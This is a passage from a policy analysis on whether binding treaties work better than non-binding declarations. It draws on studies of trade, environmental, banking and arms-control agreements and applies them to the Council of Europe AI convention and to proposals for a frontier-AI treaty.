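Research on older treaties has found that legal duties change behavior more than political promises do, but less often than one might expect. Many critics of the AI declarations want governments to replace them with a treaty because they assume a legal duty has more effect.

### What the largest review of treaty studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, and his co-authors published the first systematic review of statistical research on whether treaties work. The paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, appeared in PNAS. According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only about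 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, emissions and child labour. To put them on one scale, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A value near zero is no sign of an effect, and a value above about two is unlikely to be due to chance. They then averaged the values for six policy fields and tested which treaty features were associated with higher values.

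Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for ignoring the treaties.

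The team compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence such as a financial sanction or expulsion, seemed to help. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also did better than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text each time they accommodate another government.

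The Paris Call's signatories promised public evaluations, incident reporting and independent assessors, all of which are forms of transparency and oversight. If the pattern in older treaties holds, copying those promises into a treaty without penalties would add little. Transparency may still be necessary, because a penalty deters only if someone detects the breach, as the model of two developers showed. Enforcement in the older treaties therefore probably relied on monitoring.

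### Weaknesses of the review

A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds a cut of 20 percent, with a standard error of 10. The Z-statistics are 4 and 2, although the second treaty may have cut emissions by ten times as much. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that "no measurable effect" can also mean that too few good studies exist, though the title of the PNAS article is blunter.

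The 53 treaties are not a random sample, either. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, a figure that Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30 3 reasons why environmental treaties consistently fail* wrongly gives as the number the review analyzed. The researchers could include only treaties that someone had already studied statistically. They also left out treaties between two countries, so the review has no evidence on the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Treaties that nearly every country joins are also hard to evaluate, because few outsiders remain for comparison. The United States is the only UN member that has not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers mostly have to compare countries that joined early with those that joined later.

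The finding on enforcement may partly reflect the selection effect, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The team announced in advance, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by policy field and by enforcement, so it is less likely that the researchers searched the data for a striking pattern. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while Poirier's later definition requires a sanction or consequence from an authority.

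The finding most relevant to declarations is that treaty effects were largest in studies that measured change from signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that the negotiations, with their publicity and contacts between officials, may matter more than the legal duty. If so, a declaration could achieve much of what a treaty does, since governments negotiate and sign both. But the selection effect could produce the same pattern if governments sign when they have already decided to change course.

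### Whether monetary treaties constrain or select

In 2005 political scientists debated that possibility using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members may delay accepting this duty, and some waited decades. In 2000 Beth Simmons had found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were much less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not, even after allowing for differences in their economies. She concluded that the legal commitment restrained them.

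In response, von Stein (2005) asked in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* whether countries complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. The Fund's own practice gives reason to suspect the latter. In 1960 its board advised members to remove their restrictions as far as possible before accepting the article, and to satisfy themselves that they were unlikely to need them again. Countries that followed this advice were therefore complying before they had any duty to.

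To illustrate the statistical problem, suppose that 10 percent of the countries that accepted the article restrict payments in a given year, compared with 40 percent of the others, a gap of 30 points. The accepting countries may also be richer and hold larger currency reserves, which makes restrictions less tempting. A researcher can therefore match each accepting country with a non-accepting one that has similar income, reserves and trade. If 25 percent of those matched countries restrict payments, the gap shrinks to 15 points.

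Matching can't control for unmeasured causes, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. Von Stein tested for them by modelling the decisions to accept the article and to restrict payments together. Some countries accept the article even though their measured traits make this unlikely. If those countries also comply more than their traits predict, something unmeasured is probably driving both decisions. Von Stein found considerable evidence of this and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

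Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and make them more likely to comply. They also objected that von Stein's method needs strong assumptions about how unmeasured causes are distributed. When they matched similar countries instead, they got an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

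Neither side could settle the matter, because matching does not account for unobserved causes and the alternative method relies on assumptions that nobody can test directly. Isolating the effect of the Seoul commitments is harder, because there are only 20 companies and less than three years of data, whereas these researchers had decades of yearly data on payment restrictions.

### Soft and hard instruments on the same problem

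A declaration and a treaty are easier to compare when they address the same problem, because many of the same governments are involved in both. In the North Sea, for example, binding conventions of 1972 and 1974 covered the dumping of waste at sea and pollution from land, but the commissions that ran them usually needed consensus and moved slowly. From 1984, ministers from the surrounding countries also met at conferences that issued non-binding declarations. In London in 1987, they promised to cut the nutrients and dangerous substances reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. That promise had a baseline, a numerical target and a deadline, which most of the AI declarations lack.

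In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compared international cooperation on the North Sea, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in soft law. Escaping ratification or the costs of compliance mattered less than flexibility, including about who takes part. For example, the North Sea ministers could negotiate without Spain and Portugal, which belonged to the conventions but have no North Sea coast.

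Skjærseth and colleagues judged hard law better at getting promises carried out, partly because it more often comes with thorough preparation, verification and review. They added that governments can set up such reviews under soft law too. Most North Sea countries roughly met the target for phosphorus, largely by treating sewage and changing detergents, but missed the one for nitrogen, much of which came from farms. The European Community also adopted binding directives on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991, so the declaration can't be credited with all the cuts.

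Air pollution offers a more formal test. Under the UN's 1988 Sofia Protocol, governments agreed to hold nitrogen oxide emissions at their 1987 level, and a European directive covered some of the same countries. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in emissions in countries under a rule with the change elsewhere over the same period. It finds that the protocol's apparent effect came from the directive. The researchers call the protocol "soft" and the directive "hard", although both are legally binding. They think the European Union's ability to enforce its rules explains the difference, which fits what Hoffman's team found.

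In public health, a voluntary code and a binding treaty have both disappointed. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad in 2010. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on two surveys of officials and other experts in four high-income countries, one eleven months after the code's adoption and the other after four years. In both, most respondents said the code had led to no significant change in policy. The WHO's 2003 tobacco convention is a binding treaty with more than 180 parties. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after the convention with the trend already under way, and found no sign that the convention had sped up the worldwide decline.

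The tobacco treaty helped Uruguay defeat an investment claim that Philip Morris brought over the country's warning labels, and a non-binding code could hardly have helped as much. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the treaty was of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defense. A government that restricts a foreign company's AI model might one day want similar protection.

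### The Basel banking standards

The most widely adopted non-binding standard may be the one for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, cannot make law. In 1988 it agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans would need $8 billion. More than 100 countries later adopted the standard.

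Outside pressure helps to explain why countries followed a voluntary standard. The United States and Britain had agreed on a joint standard in early 1987, so other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Lenders may also charge a bank more if they distrust its supervisor.

The Basel standards also show the weakness of letting companies assess their own risks, as the Seoul commitments do. A 2004 revision allowed large banks to estimate risks with their own models, and banks with lower estimates needed less capital. Many banks had far too little capital when the 2008 crisis came, though the revised rules were only partly in force by then. The committee later raised its requirements and in 2012 began publishing reviews of how countries apply them. In 2014 its reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant". No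 signatory to the AI commitments has yet received such a verdict from a body it belongs to.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. Countries have phased out 98 percent of these substances, according to Earth.Org. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. Every UN member has since joined.

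The Montreal Protocol's negotiators discouraged countries from staying out by requiring members to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Each new member therefore left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer members paid into. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without asking each parliament to ratify the change.

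Companies and governments also had their own reasons to support the cuts. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The US government estimated that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than the cost of the cuts, even if the United States acted alone. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the early reductions out of self-interest anyway, which is another example of the selection effect. That explanation is weaker for the later phase-out in poorer countries, where the fund and the trade rules changed what governments stood to gain.

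Outsiders could also detect violations. In 2018 scientists used air monitoring data to show that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, which governments' own reports had not revealed. In 2019 a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. A company that trains a forbidden AI model leaves no such trace, although a large data centre uses a lot of power.

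### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 17 May 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. A survey of international AI instruments in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts it as the only binding one.

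Parties must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and equality, give people access to a remedy when an AI system has violated their rights, and maintain a framework for assessing and reducing risks. They must also consider whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty ranks high on obligation but low on precision, because each party chooses its own measures.

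The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is least demanding about the companies that build advanced models. Its principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must address the risks but may decide how, and must declare its choice. The Dutch government's treaty database lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the treaty would change little for a company that already obeys the act.

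Parties also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defense altogether. It leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could argue that this exempts most of what it does before release, including training.

No court or inspection body enforces the convention. Parties report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation. The convention therefore provides oversight without enforcement, a design that Hoffman's team found made no measurable difference. It also does not single out the most capable models. Eight of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) had negotiated or signed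 it, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

As of 23 October 2026, the convention did not yet fully bind anyone because it lacked the required ratifications. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

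The treaty can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and no EU country has signed separately, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. Until it enters into force, signatories are only obliged to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

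### Proposals for a binding treaty on frontier AI

Because that convention largely doesn't cover frontier AI, campaigners and scholars have proposed treaties that would address it directly, with measures ranging from inspections to a near-total halt.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The two claims depend on each other, because inspection alone is enough only if the governments' situation resembles the joint project described earlier rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

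*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier drafts and recommends a conditional treaty. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The institutes have no such power now. The review also describes plans for new international bodies, including an AI safety agency proposed by the campaign group PauseAI and a commission in a draft by Tolga Bilge. These plans go further than the institution that leaders asked the UN to explore in the Call for Control.

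The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published the most restrictive of these drafts in November 2025 and summarised it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. MIRI accepts these restrictions because it considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, but readers who think catastrophe unlikely will find them far out of proportion to the risk.

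Other campaigners have asked for a moratorium without drafting the rules. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence asks for scientific agreement on safety and strong public support before anyone builds it. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines propose that governments define the limits, scientists develop ways to verify them and negotiators then write a treaty, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The employees did not ask for an immediate treaty, probably because a treaty would need those tools first.

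### Verification, speed and consent

Chips are easier to inspect than software, so most of these plans count computing power. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a limit that catches every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later. Negotiators could borrow the Montreal Protocol's voting rule and let members lower the limit without ratifying again. They would still need ways to tell what a chip is computing without exposing a company's secrets. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not verify.

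Detecting a violation is of little use if nobody can respond. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can only report violations to the UN Security Council, where political deadlock blocked action over Syria's chemical weapons, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts. The United States and China each have a veto in the Council, so an AI treaty that relied on it for sanctions could never punish either of them. The practical penalty for a violation by one would be that the other stops complying.

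In September 2026, Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton called for urgent international legal work on AI (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*). Some treaties have come about quickly, so slowness is a less decisive objection to binding treaties than it seems. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took ten days in Moscow to finish the nuclear test ban treaty, which entered into force that October. However, the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they succeeded only after leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections for those.

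Consent to a binding AI treaty is harder to obtain. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described the US administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to bring about a mutual agreement. Such a threat could work as Montreal's trade rules did, by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage, but it could also persuade Beijing that the treaty is being used against it.

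Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Their statement was narrow, brief and non-binding, and it included no way to check compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a more demanding pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is plausible in principle, because arms control agreements between enemies have worked this way, but the two sides would first have to invent a brake that each could see the other apply.

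Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis. The break-ins that summer led to two declarations and a White House pledge, but no treaty negotiations. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with US law instead. They argue that if it made American companies slow down, Chinese developers would also slow, because they would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. A national law needs only one government's consent, though it leaves foreign developers free to catch up.

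### A treaty and a declaration side by side

Past agreements give a rough idea of what negotiators gain and lose by choosing one form or the other.

| Agreement | Time to agree | Coverage | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (non-binding) | Under five months after Britain announced the summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | None |
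| Basel capital standard, 1988 (non-binding) | About 18 months after the US–British accord | Leading banking countries at first, more than 100 countries later | National supervisors; published reviews since 2012 | None in the text; banks risked losing access to markets |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 (binding) | Ten days of final talks after five years of discussion | US, Soviet Union and Britain first; France and China never joined | Each side's own sensors | None beyond the right to withdraw |
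| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (binding) | Nine months of talks, then 15 months to entry into force | Every UN member today | National reports, backed by measurements of the air | Trade restrictions on outsiders; members in breach can lose privileges |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 (binding) | More than a decade of talks, then four years to entry into force | Nearly every country | Inspections by a permanent organisation | Loss of rights as a member; referral to the Security Council |
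| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 (binding) | About two years of talks; not in force by late October 2026 | 20 countries and the EU have signed, without China | Parties' own reports | None |

The Bletchley declaration was agreed quickly and included both leading AI powers, while the AI convention does not include both. The table gives little evidence that legal force brings verification and sanctions. The Basel standard acquired both without a treaty. The nuclear security summits, where countries reported on their pledges in front of one another, did so to a lesser degree. The AI convention is formally binding but has neither inspectors nor penalties.

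A binding treaty is harder to leave quietly than a non-binding commitment, but leaving is still not very difficult. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats withdrawal as a separate problem, and six months could be a long time in AI development. A government that had secretly prepared a large training run could announce its withdrawal and start the run on the day its obligations ended, leaving other parties less time to catch up. A treaty could reduce this advantage by letting inspectors stay through the notice period and for some time afterwards.

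In 1963, negotiators limited the test ban to nuclear tests that each side could detect from its own territory. An AI treaty based on the same principle might first cover the number and size of large data centres, which satellites and electricity records can reveal, and leave what happens inside them for later talks. This would be easier to agree on than any of the moratorium proposals, but it would miss a developer that trains a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre. More developers will be able to do that as training becomes cheaper.
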